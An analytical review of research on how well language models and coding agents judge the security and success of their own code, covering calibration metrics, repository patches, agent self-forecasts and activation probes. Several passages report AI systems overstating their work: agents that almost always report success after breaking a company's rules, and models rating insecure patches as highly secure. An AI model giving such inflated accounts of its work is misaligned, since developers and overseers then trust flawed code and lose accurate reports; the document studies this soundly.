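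At temperature 0, listing vulnerabilities made the ratings worse. Gemini's gap rose from 0.24 to 0.69, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. The method seems to work well at high temperatures, where GPT-4o-mini's ECE fell to about 0.07. Siddiq and colleagues count this as an improvement for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen.

The improvement may be an artefact. GPT-4o-mini's mean rating fell from about 0.70 at temperature 0 to 0.15 at temperature 1, although its secure rate fell only from 14.5% to 12.2%. Better reasoning doesn't easily explain such a drop, because the programs had hardly changed. The paper's methods section describes a single reply that contains the list and the number, but according to the results section, the method needs several generations per query. If the score partly measures agreement between those generations, it would fall as higher temperatures make them more varied, whatever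 the programs contain. Its move towards the low secure rate would then be a coincidence, and on an easier benchmark the same fall could produce underconfidence.

Even at its best, the method did not beat a constant forecast. GPT-4o-mini's Brier score at temperature 1 was 0.12, compared with 0.11 for a forecast that always used the model's secure rate at that temperature.

### The mismatch between question and label

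In the security question, Siddiq and colleagues told the models to assume that the code passes its functional tests, but they compared the answers with the joint label. They chose that label because code in use has to be both correct and secure. That is reasonable, but the label doesn't match the question they asked.

Suppose a model writes the customer lookup with a prepared statement but leaves out a library import. The program crashes, so its joint label is 0. The model could reasonably assign a 0.9 chance that the lookup would be secure if it worked, but the study would count this as overconfidence of 0.9.

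Broken programs are so common in this study that the mismatch has a large effect. Dividing the share of programs that pass the joint label by the share that work gives the conditional secure rate, which is what the question asked the models to estimate:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 35.6% | 54.0% | 14.0% |
| Secure under the joint label | 14.0% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
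| Conditional secure rate | 39% | 31% | 44% |
| Mean stated security confidence | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The models overrate their code by about 47, 24 and 41 points compared with the joint label, and by about 21, 9 and 2 points compared with the conditional secure rate. Qwen looks least secure of the three by the joint label but most secure among working programs, where its average confidence is almost right.

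This comparison is rough because the mean confidence covers all programs, while the secure rate covers only the working ones. Siddiq and colleagues ran a better check, which they call execution gating, that uses the same programs for both. They removed every program that failed its functional tests and recalculated the ECE.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
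| ECE, all programs | 0.464 | 0.252 | 0.413 |
| ECE, working programs only | 0.294 | 0.153 | 0.286 |
| Programs removed | 64.4% | 45.8% | 86.0% |

Gating removes the programs for which the question and the label disagree. These programs accounted for 31% to 39% of the original error. The study presents gating as the most effective way to improve calibration, but the models' ratings are the same before and after, so gating hasn't improved their judgment.

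The remaining error is too large to ignore. For GPT-4o-mini, it is probably still mostly overconfidence, since the model's mean rating is well above its conditional secure rate. For Qwen, the direction is unclear because its mean rating is close to its conditional secure rate. Its ECE of 0.286 could mean that it overrates some programs and underrates others, or that it rates working programs differently from broken ones. The overconfidence gap for working programs would help distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't report it.

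Chance may also inflate Qwen's figure. Only about 1,700 of its programs worked, and if either all or none of a task's programs tend to work, they could come from as few as 20 tasks. Each of the ten bins would then hold about two tasks, so a bin's observed secure rate could be far from the true one.

### Two sets of security ratings

The paper gives two different sets of results for stated security confidence on the same benchmark. The figures above come from its main results. A second table, which compares security with function, gives much lower errors:

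| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, main results | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| ECE, comparison with function | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| False trust, main results | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |
| False trust, comparison with function | 16.9% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| Mean confidence, main results | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Mean confidence, comparison with function | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

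The secure rates are the same in both sets, so the ratings must differ. Perhaps Siddiq and colleagues asked the models twice with different prompts, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. It uses the lower set as its baseline when comparing single programs with code for whole repositories.

Whether a model looks overconfident can depend on the set used. In the lower set, Gemini's mean confidence of 0.24 is below its conditional secure rate of 31%, and Qwen's 0.26 is far below its 44%. Unless the two models rated working programs much higher than broken ones, they were underconfident about the question they answered. Against the conditional rate, only GPT-4o-mini looks overconfident in both sets. Under the joint label, all three models are overconfident in both sets, although Gemini's gap in the lower set is only 0.07.

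### Security compared with function

Siddiq and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were that each program worked correctly. This functional confidence had a higher ECE than security confidence for every model at every temperature, so they conclude that models judge security more reliably than function. This would be surprising, because developers usually find vulnerabilities harder to spot than ordinary bugs.

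| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean functional confidence | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Programs that work | 35.6% | 54.0% | 14.0% |
| ECE for function | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Mean security confidence (lower set) | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Secure under the joint label | 14.0% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| ECE for security (lower set) | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Mean confidence here is the success rate plus the overconfidence gap. On average, each of the three models gave its programs more than a 90% chance of working, and each rated at least 96% of its broken programs at 80% or above. They gave much lower ratings for security.

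The lower error for security may therefore only reflect lower ratings. If GPT-4o-mini had rated every program 0.92 for function and 0.54 for security, regardless of the code, its overconfidence gaps would be the same and its ECE would still be lower for security. A model that gave cautious answers whenever a question mentioned security would do well in this comparison even if it couldn't detect any vulnerabilities.

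Skill scores allow for the different success rates, and they give a less consistent picture:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | −1.4 | −0.7 | −5.0 |
| Security, lower set | −1.6 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Security, main results | −2.1 | −0.8 | −5.3 |

With the lower set of ratings, Gemini and Qwen score higher on security than on function, while GPT-4o-mini scores lower. With the ratings from the main results, all three score lower on security, though two of the differences are small. All the scores are negative, so a constant forecast would have scored higher.

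There is some evidence, however, that GPT-4o-mini may have a sense that its code is often insecure. Only 36% of its programs worked, and 39% of the working programs were secure, yet its mean ratings were 0.92 for function and 0.54 or 0.61 for security, depending on the set. Because the two success rates were similar, they can't explain why the security ratings were closer to the truth. A general sense that its code is often insecure would make the model's average confidence more accurate, but it could still be unable to tell which programs are insecure.

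Siddiq and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call execution brittleness. Whether a program works depends on information the model doesn't have while writing it, such as which libraries are installed, how the web framework starts up and what the tests expect, so a program can look right and still fail. They argue that many vulnerabilities, by contrast, are visible in the code itself, as when a program builds a database query by joining strings or loads untrusted data with Python's `pickle` module. A model that has learned these patterns could therefore judge security from the code alone.

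This is a plausible reason for the high functional error. In the GitHub example, a model couldn't have guessed that the test would request a different address from the one in the prompt. If many failures are of this kind, the functional results reflect the tests more than the models' self-knowledge, and a benchmark with clearer requirements might show a smaller difference. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Researchers could sort the functional failures by cause, exclude those the model couldn't have foreseen, and check whether functional confidence is then better calibrated.

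The argument about security is weaker. A missing check leaves no suspicious line in the code, and Rahman and colleagues argue that such omissions are the main kind of security flaw in generated programs that work. Some security flaws also depend on context the model can't see, as some functional failures do.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found that overconfidence in coding tasks was stronger in less competent models and in rare programming languages. The functional results here seem to agree, since Qwen had both the lowest success rate and the largest error. But all three models gave nearly the same average rating, so the one that failed most often was bound to look the most overconfident. Ratings that change little with the success rate are enough to produce this pattern, even if weaker models don't rate their code any higher.

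Multiplying each program's functional and security ratings is another way to fix the mismatch between question and label. The paper doesn't report these products, but if the two ratings are unrelated across programs, multiplying their averages in the lower set gives an average product of about 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.23 for Gemini and 0.24 for Qwen. The corresponding rates under the joint label are 14%, 17% and 6%, so all three models remain overconfident. For Gemini and Qwen, the excess seems to come from the functional ratings, since their security ratings in this set are below their conditional secure rates.

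### Newer models

Siddiq and colleagues ran their experiments in February 2026, when two of their three models were already old. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and Santos de Moura and colleagues place it two generations before GPT-5.6 Luna, which dates from July 2026. In every model family they studied, the newest generation wrote more code that both worked and resisted attack than the oldest did.

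Newer models aren't safer on every kind of task, though. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) compared models including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 on ten programming scenarios. In Python, 77% of Gemini's samples contained weaknesses, compared with 63% of GPT-5's. In JavaScript, GPT-5 did worse, with weaknesses in 90% of its samples compared with 83% of Gemini's.

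Rahman and colleagues provide the closest check on recent models. In their experiments, 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were insecure, compared with 24% to 60% for the open-weight models. They measured token probability but did not ask the models to rate their confidence, so they didn't replicate the results on stated confidence. Apparently no published study has replicated those results with newer models.

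A different model or set of tasks could easily turn overconfidence into underconfidence, or the reverse. If Claude Opus 5 gave its working programs the same mean rating as GPT-4o-mini, 0.61, it would be underconfident by about 33 points on the tasks that Rahman and colleagues used. On harder tasks, a model that had learned to give high ratings might be badly overconfident.

Siddiq and colleagues expect the exact numbers to change with newer models but the overconfidence to persist. It appeared in three independently trained models, and they attribute it to how language models are trained and asked for their confidence. Their prediction is based on those three models and 100 tasks. Repeating the study on current models would take one extra call per program. To avoid the problems above, researchers should score the answers on working programs only, report an AUROC, and use tasks for which a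 secure program is known to pass all the tests.

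## Whole repositories and coding agents

Professional programmers mostly add code to projects that already have many files, where code that works on its own may not work with the rest. Siddiq and colleagues extended their study to such projects and found that the models were much more overconfident, succeeding about as often as before but rating their work far more highly. This was probably in part because the models were now repairing flaws they had been told about.

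### Fixing known flaws in real projects

The 125 tasks come from A.S.E. (also called AICGSecEval), a benchmark that Tencent develops with several universities. They cover 29 types of weakness in C, Java, PHP and Python. Each task starts from a version of a repository (a project's complete set of files) that contains a publicly recorded vulnerability. The model receives a description of the vulnerability and up to 50,000 tokens of files selected by keyword search. It replies with a patch that lists the lines to remove and add.

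The label is again joint. A patch counts as secure only if the project builds, its own tests pass, and the benchmark's exploit no longer works. The model's stated confidence that the patch is secure comes from a separate call.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, single programs (lower set) | 0.411 | 0.161 | 0.241 |
| ECE, repositories | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.734 |
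| Secure, single programs | 14.0% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| Secure, repositories | 16.4% | 11.4% | 7.3% |
| Mean confidence, single programs (lower set) | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Mean confidence, repositories | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| False trust, repositories | 83.2% | 70.1% | 73.9% |

GPT-4o-mini produced insecure patches 83.6% of the time, and 83.2% of all its patches were both insecure and rated 0.8 or above. The model gave a high rating to all but about one in 200 of its insecure patches, so a team that reviewed only patches rated below 0.8 would have missed nearly all the insecure ones. Gemini and Qwen gave high ratings to about 80% of their insecure patches.

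A high rating is also weak evidence that a patch is secure. Even if every secure patch were rated highly, 84% of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated patches would be insecure, along with 86% of Gemini's and 91% of Qwen's.

Counting only working programs removed much of the apparent overconfidence on single programs, but it removes less here. Among patches that passed the project's tests, about 41% of those from GPT-4o-mini and from Gemini were secure, and 15% of those from Qwen. The models' mean ratings are still 42 to 64 points higher than these percentages, although the ratings cover all patches, not only the working ones.

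### Differences between languages

| | C | Java | PHP | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, GPT-4o-mini | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| ECE, Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| ECE, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini's secure rate | 8.7% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini's mean confidence | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o-mini's average confidence rating was almost the same in all four languages, even though its C and Python patches failed more often. It looks best calibrated on PHP only because it succeeded most often there.

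These differences may partly be due to chance. If the tasks are split evenly, each language has about 31, and GPT-4o-mini's secure rates for C and PHP differ by only about 1.9 standard errors. The evidence for a real difference is weaker still because this pair was chosen for having the largest gap.

Models with similar calibration errors can fail in different ways. In Python, GPT-4o-mini had an ECE of 0.77 and Qwen had one of 0.81. Only 20.5% of GPT-4o-mini's patches passed the project's tests, and half of those were secure, so it failed mostly by breaking the project. Qwen's patches passed the tests 70.5% of the time, but the exploit still worked against 92% of those that passed. The vulnerable version presumably passed the existing tests, so a patch that changes nothing important can pass them too. A developer would notice GPT-4o-mini's typical failure as soon as the tests ran, but could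 easily accept Qwen's.

### Patches that do not build

A patch that doesn't build counts as insecure whatever the model wrote, because there is no running program to attack. Siddiq and colleagues therefore recalculated the ECE for only the patches that build, and split the rise from single programs to repositories into two parts:

- build failure = ECE (all patches) − ECE (patches that build)
- remainder = ECE (patches that build) − ECE (single programs)

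GPT-4o-mini's ECE rises by 0.198, from 0.463 on single programs to 0.661 on repositories. Among patches that build, the ECE is 0.499, so build failures account for 0.162 of the rise, or 82%.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, single programs | 0.463 | 0.254 | 0.414 |
| ECE, all patches | 0.661 | 0.891 | 0.601 |
| ECE, patches that build | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
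| Share due to build failure | 82% | 58% | 45% |
| Remainder | 18% | 42% | 55% |

The repository errors in this table don't match the earlier ones of 0.697, 0.721 and 0.734. The earlier figures are averages that count each language equally, and a different weighting could explain GPT-4o-mini's 0.661. It can't explain Gemini's 0.891, which is higher than Gemini's error in any single language, or Qwen's 0.601, which is lower than Qwen's error in any single language. Since both models were overconfident in all four languages, no weighting could produce those totals from the same patches and ratings.

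One possible reason is that the two calculations treat unusable patches differently. For Gemini and Qwen, the build-failure part includes patches that couldn't be merged into the project. These must be very common for Gemini, because even if it gave every failed patch a confidence of 1.0, failures would have to make up at least 77% of its patches to raise the ECE from 0.524 to 0.891.

The published percentages are also sensitive to which figures go into the formula. With the repository errors from the first table and the single-program errors beside them, build failure accounts for 69%, 35% and 44% of the rise. These estimates are no better, because they mix two inconsistent sets of results. The ECE of about 0.5 for patches that build doesn't depend on how the rise is divided.

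Some unusable patches contain correct security fixes. *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, describes models that replaced a concatenated SQL query with a prepared statement but attached the change to the wrong lines, so Git couldn't apply it. OpenAI's o3 produced a patch that merged and passed basic checks in only 0.36% of attempts. If a model rated a misplaced fix 0.9, that confidence might be justified for the SQL change but not for the line numbers.

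### A different task as well as a larger one

Siddiq and colleagues call the remainder the cross-file contribution. They argue that flaws involving several files create uncertainty that the models' ratings fail to reflect. But the remainder includes the effect of every difference between the two benchmarks except build failure, and the benchmarks differ in task as well as size. The models wrote new code for the single programs, which came from the SALLM benchmark, whereas for the repositories they repaired a flaw that the prompt had described.

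From single programs to larger projects, mean confidence rose by 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.59 for Gemini and 0.53 for Qwen, or by 0.25, 0.43 and 0.32 with the higher set of single-program ratings. The secure rate fell by about five points for Gemini and rose slightly for the other two. Harder work with unchanged ratings would have lowered the secure rate, so the main thing to explain is why the models became more confident.

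The change of task is a plausible reason. Suppose a model is told that the customer lookup allows SQL injection, and it replaces the concatenated query with a prepared statement. It has made the change the description called for, so when it is asked whether the patch is secure, a rating of 0.9 may seem modest. The patch could still fail because another file builds the same query unsafely, and that failure would be an effect of the repository. But the model might give the same high rating after repairing a standalone function.

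Other differences probably matter less. The change of language can't be the main cause, because GPT-4o-mini's ECE also rises from 0.41 to 0.77 between the two sets of Python tasks. The exploit checks only for the described flaw, so a patch can introduce a different vulnerability and still count as secure. This makes the repository label more lenient, which would tend to reduce measured overconfidence.

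Researchers could separate the effects of context and task by having a model write a function from a description alone, write the same function with the repository available, and repair a vulnerable version of it with the repository available. A difference in calibration between the first two conditions would come from the context, and a difference between the last two would come from the task.

Existing benchmarks already provide most of what the second version needs. In the published form of A.S.E., Lian and colleagues remove the vulnerable code and have the model fill the gap from a functional description and related files. That form covers only four types of weakness and relies on scanner rules written for each flaw. The 2.0 release, described in Tencent's *A.S.E (AICGSecEval)* (2025), covers 29 types and adds functional tests and exploits, so it appears to be the one Siddiq and colleagues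 used.

In SecRepoBench, models also fill gaps in code, across 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects. According to *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), a completion must compile and pass the project's unit tests, and it counts as secure if an input that crashed the original program no longer triggers a memory error. Either benchmark would also test calibration if it included one question about the model's confidence.

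### Agents' forecasts of their own success

The models in the repository test received only the files that a search had selected, and they answered once. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, lets a model explore the repository, edit files and run programs over many steps. An agent could check whether its patch builds before rating it, or look for other files that use the same query.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents predict whether they will complete a programming task. They measured task success, not security, so their results are indirect evidence here. They randomly sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which the average task changes 107 lines across about four files of a real project. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and for each,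 a separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success.

The forecasting agent could read and search files but couldn't change them or run the tests. Before the work began, it saw the task and the repository. During the work, it saw what the coding agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and the changed repository. In an adversarial version of this last review, it was told to look for bugs and report them before giving a number.

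| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review of the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Adversarial review of the patch | 61% | 62% | 47% |

All three models were overconfident at every stage, except Claude after 75% of the steps, when its mean forecast of 17% was below its true success rate. Its mean forecast rose to 61% once it could see a finished patch.

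Confidence fell during the work by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was little help in predicting which would fail. Claude's forecasts halfway through had an ECE of 0.19, better than either kind of final review, but an AUROC of only 0.52, barely better than chance.

Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the models' forecasts either. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 in the ordinary review, Gemini's was 0.53 and then 0.51, and Claude's was 0.64 and then 0.55. With 100 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75), though all three models scored lower in the review.

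Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task difficult. On one task, a change to the dark mode of the web browser qutebrowser, the agent estimating success first gave a 45% chance, because the coding agent would need to know an exact setting name from outside the repository. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. A model reviewing a database function could make the same mistake if neat code distracts it from checking where the input came from.

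### What adversarial review changes

Looking for bugs first lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

Lowering confidence on every patch would reduce the ECE of any overconfident model, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether adversarial review lowered confidence more for failed patches than for successful ones. For GPT, the drop was almost equal, at 12 points for failures and 11 for successes. Platt scaling of the ordinary forecasts gave a far lower ECE, 0.01, though that figure is too optimistic if they fitted and tested the curve on the same 100 tasks. For Gemini, confidence fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and for Claude by 16 and 8. These gaps suggest that the review found real problems, but neither is statistically significant.

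One patch shows how the search can help. The patch was meant to add an identifier to Open Library's search results, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer traced the data further and found that another function would drop the new field before users saw it. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed. Finding an injection vulnerability often also requires following a value from one file to another.

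Even so, every model's adversarial forecasts were worse than a constant forecast. Their Brier scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, compared with about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the constant.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistake. When asked before starting a task whether it would succeed, all three models agreed in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those. With adversarial review, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those, so agreement was a poor reason to skip a review under either method.

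### Agents and security

Agents may have even more trouble judging security than task success, because they get less feedback about security. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write code to carry out business tasks such as filling customer orders. The agents almost always reported success, even when they had broken the company's rules. In one case, an agent that was supposed to buy only from American suppliers picked them by looking for words like "American" in their names, although the database listed each supplier's country.

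Ivanov and colleagues suggest that agents mistake code that runs for a task done correctly. An agent can fix a misspelled field name because it causes an error message, but a purchase from the wrong country doesn't cause one. The researchers base this on 20 scenarios and didn't ask the agents for probabilities. Still, the explanation fits security well, because an agent that works until ordinary tests pass gets no sign of a flaw like the one in the customer lookup. Giving agents security tests to run might make their code more secure and their confidence more accurate.

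Apparently no published study compares agents' stated confidence with security labels. The closest recent work, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), uses 20 pairs of tasks in C and C++ projects to examine whether agents copy insecure patterns from the surrounding project. It also examines whether agents recognise the vulnerabilities in code they have written, which is closer to self-review than to calibration.

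*SecProbe* (2026) shows how confident agents should be when repairing vulnerabilities. On its 353 tasks, the agent with the highest pass rate used GLM-5.3 and fully succeeded in 27% or 28% of its runs, depending on the software connecting the model to the repository. With the same confidence as the three models in the ordinary reviews by Kaddour and colleagues, it would have been overconfident by about 33 to 50 percentage points.

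Many of the failed repairs fixed part of the problem. *SecProbe* also grades each repair on a scale where a complete one scores 100. The vulnerable projects averaged 44.5 before any repair, and the agents raised this to between 51 and 76. An agent that blocked one route of attack but missed another might reasonably report progress, but it would be wrong to call the project secure. Researchers studying agents' calibration should therefore ask them for the probability that the repair is complete, and record partial repairs separately.

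## Whether the model holds knowledge it does not state

Suppose a model writes the customer lookup with a concatenated query and then rates it 0.9 secure. It may be unable to tell this query from a safe one, or it may have that ability but not use it when it writes the code or chooses the rating. The model needs more training or an outside check in the first case, but might only need a better question in the second.

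### Two explanations for confident insecure code

A model could easily not know that its code is insecure. If it learned both safe and unsafe designs from public code, it may never have learned which ones an attacker could exploit. A confidence rating of 0.9 would then mean only that the code looks normal.

Some models seem to have learned safe habits without the reasons behind them. Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, tested 20 models from 2023 and 2024. On tasks that invite SQL injection, 89% to 100% of each model's programs were secure. On tasks that invite command injection, where outside text reaches the operating system's command line, only 6% to 33% were. Both flaws arise when a program mixes outside text into a command, so a model that understood this danger would presumably avoid both. (Each percentage comes from only 18 programs.)

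Models often write safer code after a small change to the request, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't use it. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, adding one sentence nearly doubled the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs that were both functional and secure. In a test by Morkonda and colleagues, IBM's watsonx wrote a seven-line function that was vulnerable to command injection. When they asked it to "validate and sanitize the input", it wrote 36 lines with proper checks.

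A typing error in the prompt can change whether a model includes a security check. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, asked DeepSeek-Coder-33B for a function that unpacks an archive into a folder. The model's function checked that no file would land outside the folder. When they changed "otherwise," in the prompt to "otherwiseV", the model left out the check, so an attacker's archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, altering the words "user ID" in another prompt led the model to add a check it had previously omitted.

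A model that can write a check may not be able to recognise a program that needs one, since the check may just be part of a familiar way of writing the function.

A model that knows enough to spot a vulnerability must fail to use that knowledge twice to rate its own insecure code highly, once when writing the code and again when rating it. Siddiq and colleagues asked for the rating in a separate call, after the model had finished the program. A model that wrote the unsafe query out of habit could still have noticed it on rereading and given a low rating. Experiments that change only how a model writes code therefore provide little evidence about why its ratings are too high.

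A better test would be to name a type of weakness before asking for the rating. If a model has only learned that injection is bad, its ratings should fall about equally for safe and unsafe lookups. If it can tell them apart, its ratings should fall mainly for the unsafe ones, and the AUROC should rise. GPT-4o found the flawed redirect once Firouzi and Ghafari had mentioned the type of risk, which fits the second pattern, but this is only one flaw, with no safe program for comparison. A model may also know about some weaknesses and not others, for example SQL injection but not log injection.

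### Reviewing code on request

Models sometimes include warnings in insecure code. Morkonda and colleagues found comments such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" They also found web programs that turned on debug mode, which can let outsiders run code on the server, but included a comment telling the developer to turn it off before release. They take such comments as a sign that the model was "aware" of the problem. But a model may have learned the flaw and the warning together, such as from a tutorial containing both. Researchers could check whether models give lower ratings to programs with such comments.

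The same study used GPT-4o to search 567 programs from seven tools for six types of weakness. GPT-4o reported 60 instances in the 81 programs it had written, and between 53 and 69 in each other tool's programs. Morkonda and colleagues conclude that models can find flaws in their own code and in each other's. However, they don't report what share of the flaws GPT-4o found or how often it raised false alarms.

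Mou and colleagues report that most models identify vulnerable code well but still write it. This is not strong evidence of unused knowledge, because their detection test contained 477 vulnerable programs and only 54 safe ones. A model that called everything vulnerable would get an F1 score (which combines recall and precision) of 94.6%, and two models got exactly this score. GPT-4o also scored 94.6%, which by calculation means that it flagged 475 of the vulnerable programs and 52 of the safe ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

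A second experiment, in which each model reviewed its own programs, is more informative. The published table gives each model's accuracy and its "recall", which the paper interprets as the share of vulnerable programs caught. However, the recall figures correspond to whole numbers of programs only if they describe the secure ones. Read that way, they give these rates:

| Reviewing its own code | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | AUROC |
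|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81% | 27% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 37% | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 61% | 23% | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61% | 29% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21% | 8% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 99% | 99% | 0.50 |

The AUROC treats a flag as low confidence and no flag as high confidence. On this reading, Llama-3-8B detected 21% of its own vulnerabilities, although the paper praises it for detecting 92%.

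The four OpenAI and Anthropic models could partly distinguish their own secure programs from their insecure ones, which supports the idea that they have some knowledge they don't use when writing code. However, the security labels are imperfect because they come from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B that agreed with human experts on 74% to 78% of programs. It also checked each program only for the weakness its task was likely to lead to, so some of the models' false alarms may have been real flaws of another type.

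If insecure code came mainly from missing knowledge, models that are better at recognising flaws should also write safer code. Mou and colleagues had the 20 models name the type of weakness in a program, and report that the models' ranking on this task was consistent with their ranking on writing secure code. However, the rank correlation calculated from the paper's figures is only 0.43, which could be due to chance with 20 models. Claude 3 Sonnet and ChatGLM3-6B each wrote secure code 74% of the time, although Claude scored 45 for naming weaknesses and ChatGLM scored 2. The writing test didn't check whether programs worked, so a weak model may have scored higher by leaving out required code.

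The correlation between naming weaknesses and repairing them was stronger, at 0.72. The repair prompt specifies the type of flaw, so the model doesn't have to consider security unprompted. We would expect this difference between the two correlations if models often fail to apply their security knowledge when writing code, but also if the security of the code they write is harder to measure.

Mou and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on secure programs, then added 400 examples of vulnerability detection. The extra examples raised the model's secure rate by less than two percentage points on the researchers' code-writing tasks, but from 25% to 33% on their repair task and from 26% to 35% on CyberSecEval. Learning to detect flaws may therefore help a model avoid them, at least on some tasks.

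### Why naming a flaw is easier than rating a program

Finding one real flaw shows that a program is insecure, but a reviewer who finds none still has to estimate the chance of having missed one. A model therefore needs to know how reliable its reviews are to turn them into calibrated ratings.

Let a again be the share of programs that are secure, r the share of insecure programs that the reviewer flags, and f the share of secure programs that it flags. By Bayes' rule,

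P(secure | no flag) = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − r)]

P(secure | flag) = af / [af + (1 − a)r].

In the experiment above, GPT-4o flagged 155 of its own programs as insecure, but 87 of those were secure. Of the 169 it didn't flag, 149 were secure. Calibrated ratings of the chance that a program is secure would therefore be 0.56 after a flag and 0.88 otherwise. If GPT-4o gave a rating of 0.1 whenever it flagged a program, it would be underconfident by 46 percentage points on the flagged programs, even though it flagged 68 of the 88 insecure ones.

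The calibrated ratings also depend on the secure rate. If only 39% of the programs were secure, the rate Siddiq and colleagues found among GPT-4o-mini's working programs, the ratings would fall to 0.23 for flagged programs and 0.64 for the rest.

Finding a flaw on request also tends to be easier for a model than rating the code's security. The request often names the weakness, as in Morkonda and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o, while a rating has to cover every weakness that matters.

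### How researchers train a probe

A model's answers may leave out information that its activations contain. To look for such information, researchers train a probe in these steps:

1. They collect programs that already have security labels.
2. They run the model on each program and record its activations at one layer, which is one of the successive stages of the model's computation. They usually take the activations at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers per program.
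3. They fit a small classifier that predicts the label from these numbers. The model itself doesn't change.
4. They repeat this for other layers and keep the one that works best.
5. They test the probe on programs that they didn't use to train it or to choose the layer.

The simplest probe is linear. If h is the list of activations, it estimates

P(secure | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w·h means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts only the weights w and the number b. If some combination of activations tends to be lower after concatenated queries than after prepared statements, training will find weights that pick it out.

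A probe can detect insecure code even if the model does not recognize it as insecure. The model's activations encode the text it has just read, including whether a plus sign appears next to a database call, and the probe could learn from its labels that this pattern means "insecure". A useful control is to train the same kind of classifier on simple features of the text, such as which tokens it contains. If that classifier does equally well, the probe's success is little evidence that the model knows the code is insecure.

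### Probes on finished code

In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) compared a model's answers with probes on the same data set, which pairs vulnerable and secure code for nine types of weakness. They described the weakness to the model, showed it two vulnerable and two secure examples, and asked whether a new piece of code was vulnerable, yes or no. Half the code was vulnerable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

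| Accuracy with Qwen2.5-Coder | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| Linear probe, model sees only the code | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| Linear probe, model also sees the examples | 69% | 79% | 82% |

The 7B model labeled 23% of the vulnerable code and about 24% of the secure code as vulnerable, so its answers didn't distinguish between the two. But a probe on its activations was right 79% of the time, which is the clearest evidence here that a model holds information it doesn't report.

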